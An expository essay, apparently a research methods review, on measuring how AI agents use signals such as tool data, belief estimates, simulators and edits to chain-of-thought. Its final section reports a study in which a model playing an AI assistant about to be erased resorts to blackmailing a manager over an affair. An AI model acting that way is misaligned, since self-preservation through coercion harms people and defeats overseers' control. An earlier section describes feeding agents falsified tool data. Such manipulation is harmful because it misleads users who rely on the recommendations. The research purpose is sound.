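The researchers ran every conversation twice, once with accurate tool data and once with manipulated data. In the manipulated version, they reversed the risk scores, changing Tesla's from 5 to 1, and altered the volatility and return figures to match. They also inserted headlines presenting speculative stocks as safe and added a highly leveraged fund with a false low-risk score. The agents didn't have to use the tools, but they almost always did.

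For one cautious user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil when it had accurate data. Their average risk score was 1.5. When the data was manipulated, it recommended Simon Property Group, 3M and Amazon, which all had a true risk score of 4. The agent filtered for low-risk stocks in both cases and treated the figures it received as accurate.

The standard quality score hardly registered such changes. That score was normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of ranked recommendations. It adds up expert grades for the items on a list, giving less weight to those further down, and divides the total by the highest total possible:

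NDCG = DCG / IDCG, where DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is the grade of the stock in position k, and IDCG is the DCG of an ideal list. The grades were the same for every user, whatever their attitude to risk. Amazon and Verizon had similar grades, so replacing one with the other changed the score little, even when the user had asked for safety.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, NDCG fell only from 0.744 to 0.723 when the data were manipulated, while the share of turns with at least one stock above the user's risk limit rose from 78.3% to 92.6%. Across seven models, that share ranged from 65% to 93% with manipulated data. The study's later version, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and reports a range of 65% to 99%, with quality scores again nearly the same as in clean sessions.

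These percentages exaggerate the damage if read alone, because unsuitable recommendations already appeared in 46% to 78% of turns with accurate data in the earlier version. The relevant figure is the increase over that baseline. Wu and colleagues attribute the high baseline partly to the small choice of stocks and to a rule that counts a whole turn as unsuitable if any one stock exceeds the limit. They also deliberately made the manipulation extreme.

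The damage became visible when the researchers recalculated NDCG with a grade of zero for any stock above the user's limit. On this version, the agents scored only 51% to 74% of their clean-session quality, compared with 99% to 125% on the ordinary version. Both calculations used the same conversations and recommendations.

The study also measured how much the recommendations themselves changed, using a drift score that is zero for identical lists and rises as their contents and order diverge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, full manipulation produced an average drift of 0.384. Two runs with the same accurate data differed by 0.174, so a good part of that drift was ordinary variation, but the manipulation clearly added to it.

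One of the study's smaller findings is a statistically significant drift of 0.176 when only the headlines were manipulated. But Wu and colleagues tested that drift against zero. Two clean runs differed by 0.174, so the headlines seem to have had almost no effect on the recommendations. As with the Werewolf replica, a repeat run under unchanged conditions is a better baseline than zero.

A score can also exaggerate the benefit of a signal. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) measured how much curated material helped AI agents with financial tasks, and its audit found that three scoring rules partly rewarded presentation instead of analysis. One accepted a risk label only if the wording matched the expected answer exactly, so an agent could gain marks by using that wording without analysing the risks any better. Correcting all three rules reduced the measured benefit on risk identification from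 +0.376 to +0.079, though the average across tasks fell only from +0.218 to +0.192.

Unlike NDCG, the win rate in Werewolf measures what the players are trying to achieve, but each decision affects it only indirectly. Counts of specific decisions, such as wrong poisonings, are more direct measures. For the forcing test, however, Gao and colleagues report agreement, wins and the accuracy of the estimate, but not wrong poisonings or how often good players voted for a werewolf. The strict prompt could have improved or worsened those choices without noticeably changing the win rate.

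### Rejecting the prompt without rejecting the signal

Intention-to-treat analysis does directly answer the practical question of whether to adopt the strict prompt. Agents in use would presumably follow the prompt as loosely as agents in the test did, so its effect under imperfect compliance is the one a designer would get. The test produced no evidence that the prompt improves results, which is reason enough to keep the gated version.

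Gao and colleagues go slightly beyond their result when they say they rejected forced consumption "with evidence". They found no good evidence that the prompt helps, but it may still help, because their interval includes a gain of up to ten points. To show that it offers no worthwhile gain, they would need an interval narrow enough to exclude one. An interval of ±5 points would require about 730 games per arm, and the observed difference would also have to be close to zero or negative.

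To show that the estimate is useless, an experiment would need more games, and its agents would have to use the estimate far more under the strict prompt than under the gated one. Suppose again that full uptake was worth 50 points of win rate. With 80 games per arm, the strict prompt would have had to raise agreement from 25% to nearly 70% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

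## What if the signal is nearly uninformative when it is enforced?

Following a signal more closely helps only if the signal gives useful information about what to do. Gao and colleagues suspect that it often didn't, because the belief estimate was flat at many of the moments when agents had to act. That may be true, but flatness alone doesn't make forcing harmful, and a signal that is flat most of the time can still be worth following every time.

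### Flat, sharp and calibrated

Suppose one werewolf is left and Anna, a villager, has four suspects. The table shows three estimates she might see.

| Suspect | Flat | Tied at the top | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Carl | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Dana | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ed | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 1.99 bits | 1.68 bits | 0.84 bits |

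The margin compares only the top two names. Entropy measures uncertainty across the whole list:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 2 bits when four suspects are equally likely and 0 when the werewolf is certain. The flat and tied estimates have the same margin, but the tied one nearly rules out Dana and Ed. If its probabilities are right, a vote for Ben hits the werewolf 42% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. A small margin therefore means that Carl is almost as likely as Ben to be the werewolf, but Ben can still be a good choice.

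The published Werewolf results report the average separation between werewolves and other players, but no margins or entropies. The low separation of 0.043 in the good-side-only arm could come from thousands of nearly flat estimates, or from a few sharp estimates among many that were completely flat. In the same arm, at least one of the top two suspects was a werewolf 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for a random pair from eight players.

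A signal is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 40% of the players it rates at 0.40 are werewolves. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that a calibrated signal can still be uninformative. An estimate that always gave each of a villager's eight opponents a probability of 0.375 would be calibrated, because three of the eight are werewolves, but it wouldn't help the villager choose between them.

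Gao and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 for a werewolf, 0 for anyone else), where lower is better. The main belief arm scored 0.160, while assigning every player a probability of 0.375 would score 0.234. But the pooled score again includes werewolves, who know their teammates. If the werewolves' estimates were perfect and made up a third of the total, and the good side always answered 0.375, the average would be 0.156. The score is therefore not evidence that the good side's estimates were informative.

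### When following a flat signal does harm

Let K be everything the agent knows, and suppose the signal gives the correct probability p(j) that each player j is a werewolf, given K. A vote for player j then hits a werewolf with probability p(j), whatever reasoning led to it. No player's probability is higher than the top suspect's, so:

hit rate of the top choice = E[max p(j)] ≥ hit rate of any other rule based on K

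With the flat estimate in the table, an agent that would have voted for Ed gains six percentage points in expected hit rate by switching to Ben. The gain is small, but following the signal can't lower that rate.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Simeone proves that acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy among those that use only the forecast, but an agent that has also heard Carl contradict himself can do better. So when the agent must name someone, forcing lowers its hit rate only if the signal is miscalibrated or the agent knows something the signal omits.

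Both probably hold in Werewolf, because the update rules are set by hand and the agents can read speeches that the software doesn't. An agent may notice an evasive answer or fall for it. The results don't report how often good players voted for a werewolf without the estimate, so we can't tell whether the agents' extra knowledge made their votes more accurate than the estimate's top choice.

A sharp estimate may be more dangerous than a flat one. In the earlier example, a second accusation raised Carl's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. If the second accuser was a werewolf repeating the first, the estimate would become sharper without any new evidence. Gao and colleagues plan to publish how their software handles duplicate evidence. They could also check calibration directly by comparing the saved belief states, nearly 83,000 from the main belief arm alone, with the players' true roles, which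 the game engine recorded.

The argument about hit rates doesn't cover decisions where the agent can choose not to act. Suppose poisoning a werewolf helps the witch's side as much as poisoning a villager hurts it. She should use the poison only when her suspect is more than 50% likely to be a werewolf. If her top suspect is only 42% likely to be one, ordering her to poison that player would hurt her side on average, even if the estimate were perfectly calibrated and included everything she knew.

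It also does not cover werewolves, whose top suspects are usually their own teammates. Their estimates are by far the sharpest, with a separation of 0.803 when only they had access. A confidence gate based on the margin would therefore open most often for werewolves, who have the best reason to ignore their estimates. Unless the prompt exempted them, werewolves who obeyed it would vote against one another, and the good side would win more often without reasoning any better.

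### Forcing everywhere or only when the signal is sharp

An invented example shows how a signal that is usually flat can still be worth enforcing. Left alone, an agent votes for a werewolf 45% of the time. The signal's top choice is a werewolf 85% of the time when the signal is sharp and 42% when it is flat, and the signal is sharp in 20% of decisions. If the agent obeys perfectly, its hit rates are:

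forcing everywhere: 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 42% = 50.6%

gating: 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 45% = 53%

Forcing everywhere gains 5.6 points and gating gains 8. Forcing loses three points on each flat decision but gains 40 on each sharp one, so it breaks even when the share of sharp decisions, s, satisfies 40s = 3(1 − s), which gives s = 3/43, or about 7%. Enforcing the signal everywhere would still produce a net gain if it were flat in nine decisions out of ten. Forcing fails only if sharp decisions are very rare, or if following a flat signal is much worse than relying on the agent's own judgement.

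If the strict Werewolf prompt applied at every margin, it differed from the gated one mainly in its instructions for when the estimate was flat. In the invented example, the same comparison would show a loss of 2.4 points, even though following the signal when it was sharp gained eight points.

The example assumes that the agent does equally well on sharp and flat decisions. In practice, evidence that makes the signal sharp may also make the answer clearer to the agent. The table keeps the agent's overall hit rate at 45% but varies its hit rates on sharp and flat decisions.

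| Agent's own performance | Hit rate on sharp decisions | Hit rate on flat decisions | Gain from forcing everywhere | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | 45% | 45% | 5.6 points | 8 points |
| Better when the evidence is clear | 70% | 38.75% | 5.6 points | 3 points |

In the bottom row, forcing everywhere beats gating because the signal does better than the agent even when it is flat. The best threshold therefore depends on where the signal outperforms the agent, which you can't tell from the margin alone.

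The same dependence appears in Kawada and Kellis's experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). They measured how often models solved each problem unaided, then showed them a suggested answer. On arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved unaided, a wrong suggestion close to the right answer raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that they always solved unaided, the same kind of suggestion lowered that share to 40.8%.

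Kawada and Kellis calculate how reliable a source must be before consulting it helps:

minimum reliability = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

G is the model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. A model with G = 60%, P⁺ = 95% and P⁻ = 25% benefits only if the source is right more than half the time, because (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻) = 0.35 / 0.70. A weaker model with G = 20%, P⁺ = 90% and P⁻ = 10% benefits from any source that is right more than 12.5% of the time.

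For all nine models tested on arithmetic, this threshold varied so much with problem difficulty that no rule based only on the source's reliability was optimal. Always consulting the source could still come close. When the source was right 80% of the time, this was at most 9.5 points less accurate than the best rule, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points less accurate. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to more capable models.

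*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes a system that uses a gate of this kind for models that solve mathematics problems by writing code. When the model calls the tool, the system pauses it and calculates its confidence in the code. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system inserts text directing the model to accept the result. Below the threshold, the system omits this text but doesn't tell the model to disregard the result.

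A gate like this depends on an accurate measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that calibrated confidence is hard to obtain when agents use tools. An agent may be overconfident that it needs a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) adds that the miscalibration depends on the type of tool.

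### A gate that seldom opens

Gating makes sense as a way to use a signal, but it makes a causal test harder to read. The rule can change only the decisions where it applies, so an average over all decisions dilutes its effect:

average effect = share of decisions where the gate opens × effect on those decisions

In the invented example, a 40-point improvement on 20% of decisions averages out to eight points across all decisions. If the gate opened on only 5% of decisions, the average would be two points, and an evaluator could easily conclude that a very useful signal doesn't help.

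Companies that test changes to their websites face the same problem when most visitors never reach the altered page. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to estimate the effect among visitors who reach the page and multiply it by the share who do. Leaving out the other visitors removes their random variation from the estimate. In the Werewolf example, detecting the rise from 45% to 53% across all decisions would take about 610 decisions per arm, with 80% power and independent decisions. Detecting the rise from 45% to 85% among sharp decisions would take only 19 sharp decisions per arm, which an evaluator could expect to find among about 95 decisions.

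The evaluator needs to know which decisions would have opened the gate, even in the arm without the rule. The Werewolf software can identify them because it can maintain the estimate without showing it to the agents. The outcome measure also needs to cover only those decisions. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) distinguishes measures based only on the affected cases from measures that also include other cases. The hit rate on sharp votes is based only on the affected decisions, but the win rate also depends on every other decision in the game.

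An evaluator should report results by margin band, such as below 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.30 and above 0.30. The bands should be fixed before the evaluator sees any outcomes. Otherwise, an evaluator who keeps trying cut-offs will eventually find one that seems to show an effect. An early forced vote can also change who survives and what people say, and so which later decisions are sharp. Comparing only the first eligible decision in each game, or replaying both conditions from the same saved position, avoids this problem.

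### When the agent has already reached the same conclusion

A sharp, accurate signal can also produce no effect because the agent didn't need it. Suppose Ben accuses Carl, and the accusation both convinces Anna and causes the estimate to rank Carl first. Ordering Anna to follow the estimate doesn't change her vote, since she was going to vote for Carl anyway. But the accusation matters a great deal, because without it Anna might have voted for someone else and the estimate might have ranked someone else first.

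Value-of-information theory, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, makes this precise. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. For a signal S and an agent that already knows K:

value of S = E[max E(u | a, S, K)] − E[max E(u | a, K)]

Here u is the payoff, a is the action, and each maximum is over the available actions. If the investor's adviser tells her to keep shares she would have kept anyway, the advice is worth nothing to her that day, even if it is well founded.

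Free information never has negative value for an agent that uses it perfectly, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent ordered to obey the information loses that option, so the value can be negative. Real models don't use information perfectly even when they are allowed to ignore it. Kawada and Kellis calculate that two of their models lost up to 21 and 26 points of accuracy compared with an ideal reasoner that began with the same beliefs.

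*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from what it adds to a person's existing knowledge. An expert may gain almost nothing from an AI that would greatly help a beginner, and making the AI more accurate may not help her if it improves only on things she already knows. In line with this, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more with an AI model whose information complemented their own.

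The Werewolf estimate is unusually redundant because the software builds each player's estimate entirely from events that the player can see, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. If its content helps a real model, it must organize the evidence better than the model does alone, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it works as a compact summary of a long game. Forcing agents to follow the estimate can test whether that summary improves their choices. To learn whether the underlying evidence matters, an evaluator would have to change the evidence, for example by removing Ben's accusation from both the transcript and the estimate.

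If the signal and the agent have different information, forcing the agent to follow the signal discards some of it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared a language-model forecaster with market prices on a set of questions where the market was more accurate. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the model, was more accurate than either. Forcing the model to copy the market price would have improved its forecasts but discarded the information it could add.

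Even choosing between two answers can score higher than always following one. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) held a model's answers and an expert model's answers fixed, and used a rule outside the model to pick whichever had the higher expected score. This raised scores by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. A forced arm that requires the agent to adopt the signal's top choice can't measure these gains, so it may understate how useful the signal is to an agent that combines it with its own judgement.

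## What else changes when use is made compulsory?

Requiring an agent to use a signal can also take up its time, lengthen its context and change how it approaches the task. These side effects can change performance even when the signal is accurate. For example, in the simulator study by Qian and colleagues, agents did worse when they had to consult forecasts, even though the forecasts came from a copy of the task itself.

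### Accurate forecasts and worse results

The study used four tasks to test nine models that can read images and text. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it looks for an object in a simulated room. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves blocks with a robot arm, and in Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent could name up to three actions per turn, and each episode lasted at most 15 turns.

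To simulate, the agent named actions, and the software carried them out in a copy of the current state, leaving the real task unchanged. The agent then received up to three images of the result. In the hidden mode, the prompt didn't mention the simulator. In the optional mode, the prompt explained how to use it and gave an example. In the compulsory mode, the prompt required the agent to simulate its intended actions before every real turn.

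The second column of the table gives the share of episodes in which the agent used the simulator at least once when it was optional. The other columns give success rates across the four tasks.

| Model | Voluntary use | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
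| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access made little difference to most models. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so the uncertainty on a difference between two modes is about ±5 points. Most of the changes in the optional column are no larger than that. The drops in the compulsory column range from 9 to 25 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

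When simulation was compulsory, average success across the nine models fell on every task. It fell from 60% to 50% on FrozenLake, from 43% to 24% on Navigation, from 32% to 16% on PrimitiveSkill, and from 1.7% to 0.9% on Sokoban, which the agents almost never solved in any mode. With optional access, average success fell by only three points on Navigation and five on PrimitiveSkill, and hardly changed on the other two tasks. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may make better use of a simulator.

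### What went wrong

Qian and colleagues read 60 cases closely and listed reasons why simulation helped or hurt. They then had GPT-4o compare each agent's attempts with and without the simulator and choose the main reason for the difference. Its choices matched theirs in about 82% of the 60 cases.

When simulation hurt, the agent had often fallen into a loop, repeating actions or revising its plan without getting closer to the goal. Some agents planned far more than the task needed, and others misread the images they got back. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than compare several options. The researchers conclude that the main weakness lies in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

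The simulator ran the task itself, so bad forecasts can't explain these failures. But the agents couldn't know how accurate it was. The prompts in both modes described its output as "predictive, not authoritative", and the Navigation prompt for the optional mode added that reality might differ. An agent that took this seriously would have given an accurate forecast too little weight. The compulsory prompt also advised agents to simulate again if they were unsure about a result, which may have encouraged some of the loops.

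### The cost in turns

The compulsory mode had another disadvantage, which the researchers don't discuss. In their published procedure, each simulation uses one of the 15 turns, so an agent that simulates once before every real turn can take at most seven real turns. With the simulator hidden, the models averaged between 7.5 and 12.9 turns on Navigation, so many of them would have run out of turns even if they had followed the instruction perfectly.

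Compulsory simulation left the agents fewer turns for acting. In the published averages, they took 8.6 turns per episode with the simulator hidden, all of them real. With compulsory simulation, they took 12.7 turns, but about eight were simulations and only 4.6 were real. On Navigation, GPT-5-mini spent 12.2 turns simulating and only 1.3 acting, and its success rate fell from 66% to 21%. GPT-4o-mini averaged less than one real turn per episode on the same task.

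Qian and colleagues write that the number of steps didn't differ meaningfully between modes and so was probably not a main cause of the drop. But by their own figures, the average episode was almost 50% longer in the compulsory mode. They also find that agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, and read this as a sign of confusion. That may be right, but each simulation also used up a turn, so some of the relationship would appear even if the agents weren't confused.

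The turn limit can't explain the whole drop in success. GPT-5-mini could have taken about seven real turns on Navigation but took 1.3, so it was clearly simulating too much. Repeating the compulsory mode without counting simulations towards the limit would help separate the two causes. If success recovered, the limit would have caused most of the drop.

On FrozenLake, which most models finish in a few turns, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% with the simulator hidden to 91% with compulsory simulation. It solved 12 boards it had failed before and failed three it had solved. However, it also reached 89% when simulation was optional, using the simulator on only 13 of the 64 boards. It may have picked the boards where simulating helped most, or the improvement may have had little to do with simulation.

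### A call is not uptake

The instruction to simulate also affected models very differently. GPT-5 used the simulator at least once in 89% of compulsory episodes, but it averaged 4.4 simulations and 6.9 real turns per episode, so at least a third of its real turns had no simulation of their own. GPT-4o-mini ran between five and six simulations for each real turn, but an evaluator who checked only whether each episode contained a call would have rated it fully compliant.

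Even requiring a call before every action would guarantee only that the simulator's output is available, not that the model uses it. The study's second set of experiments offers a test of this difference. The same models answered multiple-choice questions about images, and the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced new images from the model's description of the requested view.

GPT-5 never used the video generator when it was optional. When it was compulsory, GPT-5 used it for 98% of questions, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 68% to 67%. This could mean that the generated images had no influence, or that they corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

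The results for 3DSRBench, a set of questions about spatial relations, help decide between these explanations. The table compares GPT-5's answers in each mode with its answers when the generator was hidden.

| Mode | Questions with a call | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 0% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Compulsory | almost 100% | 6.5% | 6.4% |

The study labels these changes as cases where the simulator helped or hurt. That can't be correct in the optional mode, because GPT-5 never called the simulator, so those changes must have come from the different prompt or from ordinary variation between runs. Making the call compulsory produced no more changes, so there is no sign that GPT-5 used the images, though they could still have influenced a few answers without altering the totals. There is some evidence of an effect on MMSI, a harder set of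 questions, where 12.5% of answers changed from right to wrong in the compulsory mode and 8.9% in the optional mode.

### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention fat-handed if it changes other things that affect the outcome besides its target. Compulsory simulation fits this description. It was meant to change how much agents used the forecasts, but it also left them less time to act and gave them longer, more insistent instructions.

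A standard example is a drug trial in which patients recover because they expect the treatment to work. The researcher gives them the drug and they get better, but the drug itself may do nothing. The philosopher James Woodward uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, where he also sets out conditions for a proper intervention that he developed with Christopher Hitchcock. Suppose we want to know whether a cause affects an outcome. In plain words, the conditions are:

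- The intervention alone determines the cause, and overrides whatever normally determines it.
- The intervention has no effect on the outcome except through the cause.
- Nothing that brings about the intervention affects the outcome by some other route.
- All other causes of the outcome stay as they were, apart from those through which the intervention does its work.

In the simulator study, the intervention is the instruction to simulate, the cause is uptake of the forecasts, and the outcome is success. The third condition holds because the researchers ran every task in every mode, regardless of how the agent was doing. The first fails because the agents still decided how often to simulate and how to interpret the results. The lost turns violate the second and fourth conditions because they reduce success whatever the forecasts contain.

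If we assume for simplicity that the separate effects add up, then:

effect of compulsion = effect of using the forecasts + effect of losing turns + effect of the extra instructions

Averaged over the nine models, success was 15 points lower with compulsory simulation than with the simulator hidden. Even if the extra instructions made no difference, the forecasts could have been useless while the lost turns lowered success by 15 points, or they could have added 10 points while the lost turns reduced it by 25. The experiment measures only the total effect, so the drop doesn't show that the forecasts themselves did any harm.

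The extra effects can also improve performance. An instruction to consult a forecast before every move might make a hasty agent slow down and look at the board again. The agent would then do better even if the forecasts were worthless, and a placebo signal with irrelevant content would help just as much. A similar effect may explain the Werewolf results, where the good side won more often than in the baseline even when only the werewolves could see the estimate.

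Encouragement designs can provide good evidence without meeting Woodward's first condition. The other three conditions matter more in practice, because violating any of them can produce an effect unrelated to the signal.

### When the treatment changes who the model is playing

Some side effects are much harder to see than lost turns. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied experiments in which language models play human users. A researcher might tell a model that it is a 30-year-old man, have it talk to one of two health-coaching programs and then ask how satisfied it is. Because the description is the same for both programs, this looks like a controlled experiment on identical people.

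The description leaves out almost everything about the man, so the model fills in the rest from context. It may start to answer as a serious athlete if the coach discusses training in technical terms, or as someone who rarely exercises if the coach keeps to general advice. The two conditions then differ in the person being simulated as well as in the coach.

Suppose athletes would give either coach 8 out of 10 and inactive people would give either coach 6, so neither coach is better. If the model plays an athlete 70% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the general one, the average ratings are:

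technical coach: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4

general coach: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6

The technical coach appears to be 0.8 points better. Lin and colleagues express the general problem in a formula, where A is the treatment, L is what the description specifies and X is everything about the person, including what the description leaves out. A real experiment averages the results over a fixed population, P(X | L). A simulated one averages them over P(X | A, L), which can change with the treatment. They show that:

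observed effect = true effect + bias from the change in population

Random assignment doesn't remove this bias. It ensures the people in two groups are similar before treatment, but here the model makes up the missing details after seeing the treatment.

Negative control outcomes, an idea from epidemiology, can detect the problem. These are outcomes that the treatment couldn't change in a real experiment but that would change if the model were playing a different person. For example, a conversation about a book can't change someone's race or citizenship. If simulated users report a different race depending on whether the program praised or criticized the book, the model must be playing different people in the two conditions.

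The researchers tested six models. In a simulated opinion survey, each user read one of two leading statements about immigration and then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In two other experiments, a program discussed a book or film in a positive or negative way, and the user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The users also answered questions about their race, citizenship, party and political ideology. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

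They measured the difference between the two conditions with the total variation distance, where Z is the answer to a negative control question:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

For example, suppose 50% of simulated users describe themselves as liberal, 30% as moderate and 20% as conservative after hearing a book praised. After hearing it criticized, the figures are 35%, 30% and 35%. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15, so at least 15% of the users in one group would have to change their answer to match the other group.

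Lin and colleagues found substantial distances across models and experiments, though two of the smaller and older models showed very little change in the film experiment. Adding detail to the descriptions often reduced the distance, especially when the details were relevant to the study's question, but adding general facts such as income and marital status sometimes increased it. The measured treatment effects also shifted as the researchers added the first few details, and then stabilized, which suggests that the changing population had been distorting them.

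Some of the measured distance is probably noise. As the researchers point out, random variation keeps the distance above zero even when the two conditions are the same. Most of their experiments ran each user 30 times per condition. With that many runs, a user who answers a yes-or-no question at random would produce an average distance of about 0.10. More detailed descriptions may also make answers more consistent, which would lower the distance by reducing this noise. Some of the questions are also imperfect controls. A leading statement about immigration could affect how a real person describes their politics, so race and citizenship are safer choices.

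Nobody has yet applied this method to the Werewolf agents, but the same thing could happen to them. An instruction to play a villager leaves the villager's personality open, and a stern instruction to follow the estimate might lead the model to play a more timid villager. It would then speak and vote differently even when the estimate provided no guidance.

Negative control outcomes could reveal this. In the simulator study, agents had to describe the current image before they ran a simulation, so their first description in each episode can't depend on a forecast they haven't seen. If those descriptions were less accurate in the compulsory mode, the instructions must have affected the agents. In Werewolf, an evaluator could use a separate copy of the conversation to ask each agent which players are still alive. The estimate shouldn't change the answer, so a difference in answers between prompts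 would point to a side effect. Even if the answers matched, the prompts could still differ in ways this question doesn't measure.

### Replacing the agent's action

When software overrides the agent and carries out the signal's recommendation, compliance is no longer a problem, but the experiment now tests the signal as a controller, not the agent's use of it. A strong agent and a weak one would get the same result on any decision the software made for them.

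When a task consists of a single decision, the test is hardly worth running because the success rate is just the accuracy of the signal's top choice. An evaluator can calculate that without the agent. In a longer task, overriding the agent can cause new problems. For example, a Werewolf agent might defend Carl, and the software might then vote against him on the agent's behalf. The other players would notice the contradiction and might suspect the agent, even though its reasoning was consistent.

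Some signals don't recommend an action. The simulator only shows what would happen if the agent took a given action, so the evaluator must add a rule for choosing one. On FrozenLake, the agent can make up to three moves per turn, each in one of four directions, so each turn has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible sequences. If the ice has no random slips, a short program could try them all in the simulator and keep searching until it found a safe path to the gift.

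If the program solved nearly every board, the simulator would contain enough information for the task, and the poor results in the compulsory mode would have to come from how the agents used it or from the side effects of forcing them. If the program did badly, either the signal or the rule for acting on it could be at fault.

Action replacement is the right test for systems that impose a signal on an agent, even though it bypasses the agent's reasoning. Suppose a bank uses an agent to process payments, and its software blocks any payment that a fraud detector scores above a set limit. The bank wants to know whether the whole system loses less money with the block in place. It doesn't need to know whether the agent understands the fraud score or would have acted on it voluntarily.

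The result applies only if the test matches the system the bank will use. The test needs the same limit and the same message to the agent when a payment is blocked. It should also continue after the block, because the agent may then split the payment into smaller ones that pass. The bank also couldn't use the result to predict what would happen if it only showed the agent the score and let the agent decide.

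## Does text placed in a model's reasoning act like its own thinking?

To influence an agent's reasoning without overriding its action, an evaluator can write the signal into its chain of thought. This is like the investor's family writing "this stock looks too risky" in her notebook, imitating her handwriting, and watching what she does next. Models often change their reasoning right after such an insertion, but if they can keep reasoning, they frequently reach the answer they would have given without it.

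### How to edit a chain of thought

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. An experimenter can therefore save a finished chain, cut it after some sentence, add or change text at the cut, and have the model continue from there. The text up to the cut is called the prefix. Because the model's choices are partly random, the experimenter samples many continuations and compares them with continuations of the unedited prefix:

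effect of an insertion = P(outcome | prefix + inserted sentence) − P(outcome | prefix)

If an agent makes a threat in 60 of 100 continuations of a prefix, but in 45 of 100 after the experimenter adds "But is that ethical?", the added sentence changes the threat rate by −15 percentage points. In an early test of this kind, Lanham and colleagues altered models' chains of thought to see whether the final answers changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023).

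The model has no record of which tokens it wrote and which someone else supplied. It assigns the same next-token probabilities to identical text, whoever wrote it. Inserted text can therefore differ from the model's own thinking only in its wording and in how well it fits the surrounding text.

### Sentences the model could have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two in a scenario where the model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that a manager is about to erase the assistant and is having an affair. In some reasoning chains, the model decides to blackmail him.

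The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. For the off-policy edits, they wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model's chains, or from the same model's chains in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they had the model write many possible next sentences from the point where the chain was cut and kept those with the intended meaning.

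Off-policy sentences had close to zero effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see the model's first reaction, and repeated this with mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
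|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But handwritten sentences changed its immediate plan in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as resampled ones (67.4%). They often changed the next step without changing the final decision.

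One reason may be that a change of plan can go in any direction. In one example, the model was thinking about the manager's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling others about the affair so that the company would remove him. This was a change of plan, but not the kind the researchers intended.

### What else selection may pick out

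Resampled sentences may have a stronger effect because they fit the model's train of thought. Sentences from the same model's other chains did no better than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style isn't enough. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these were less effective than resampled ones.

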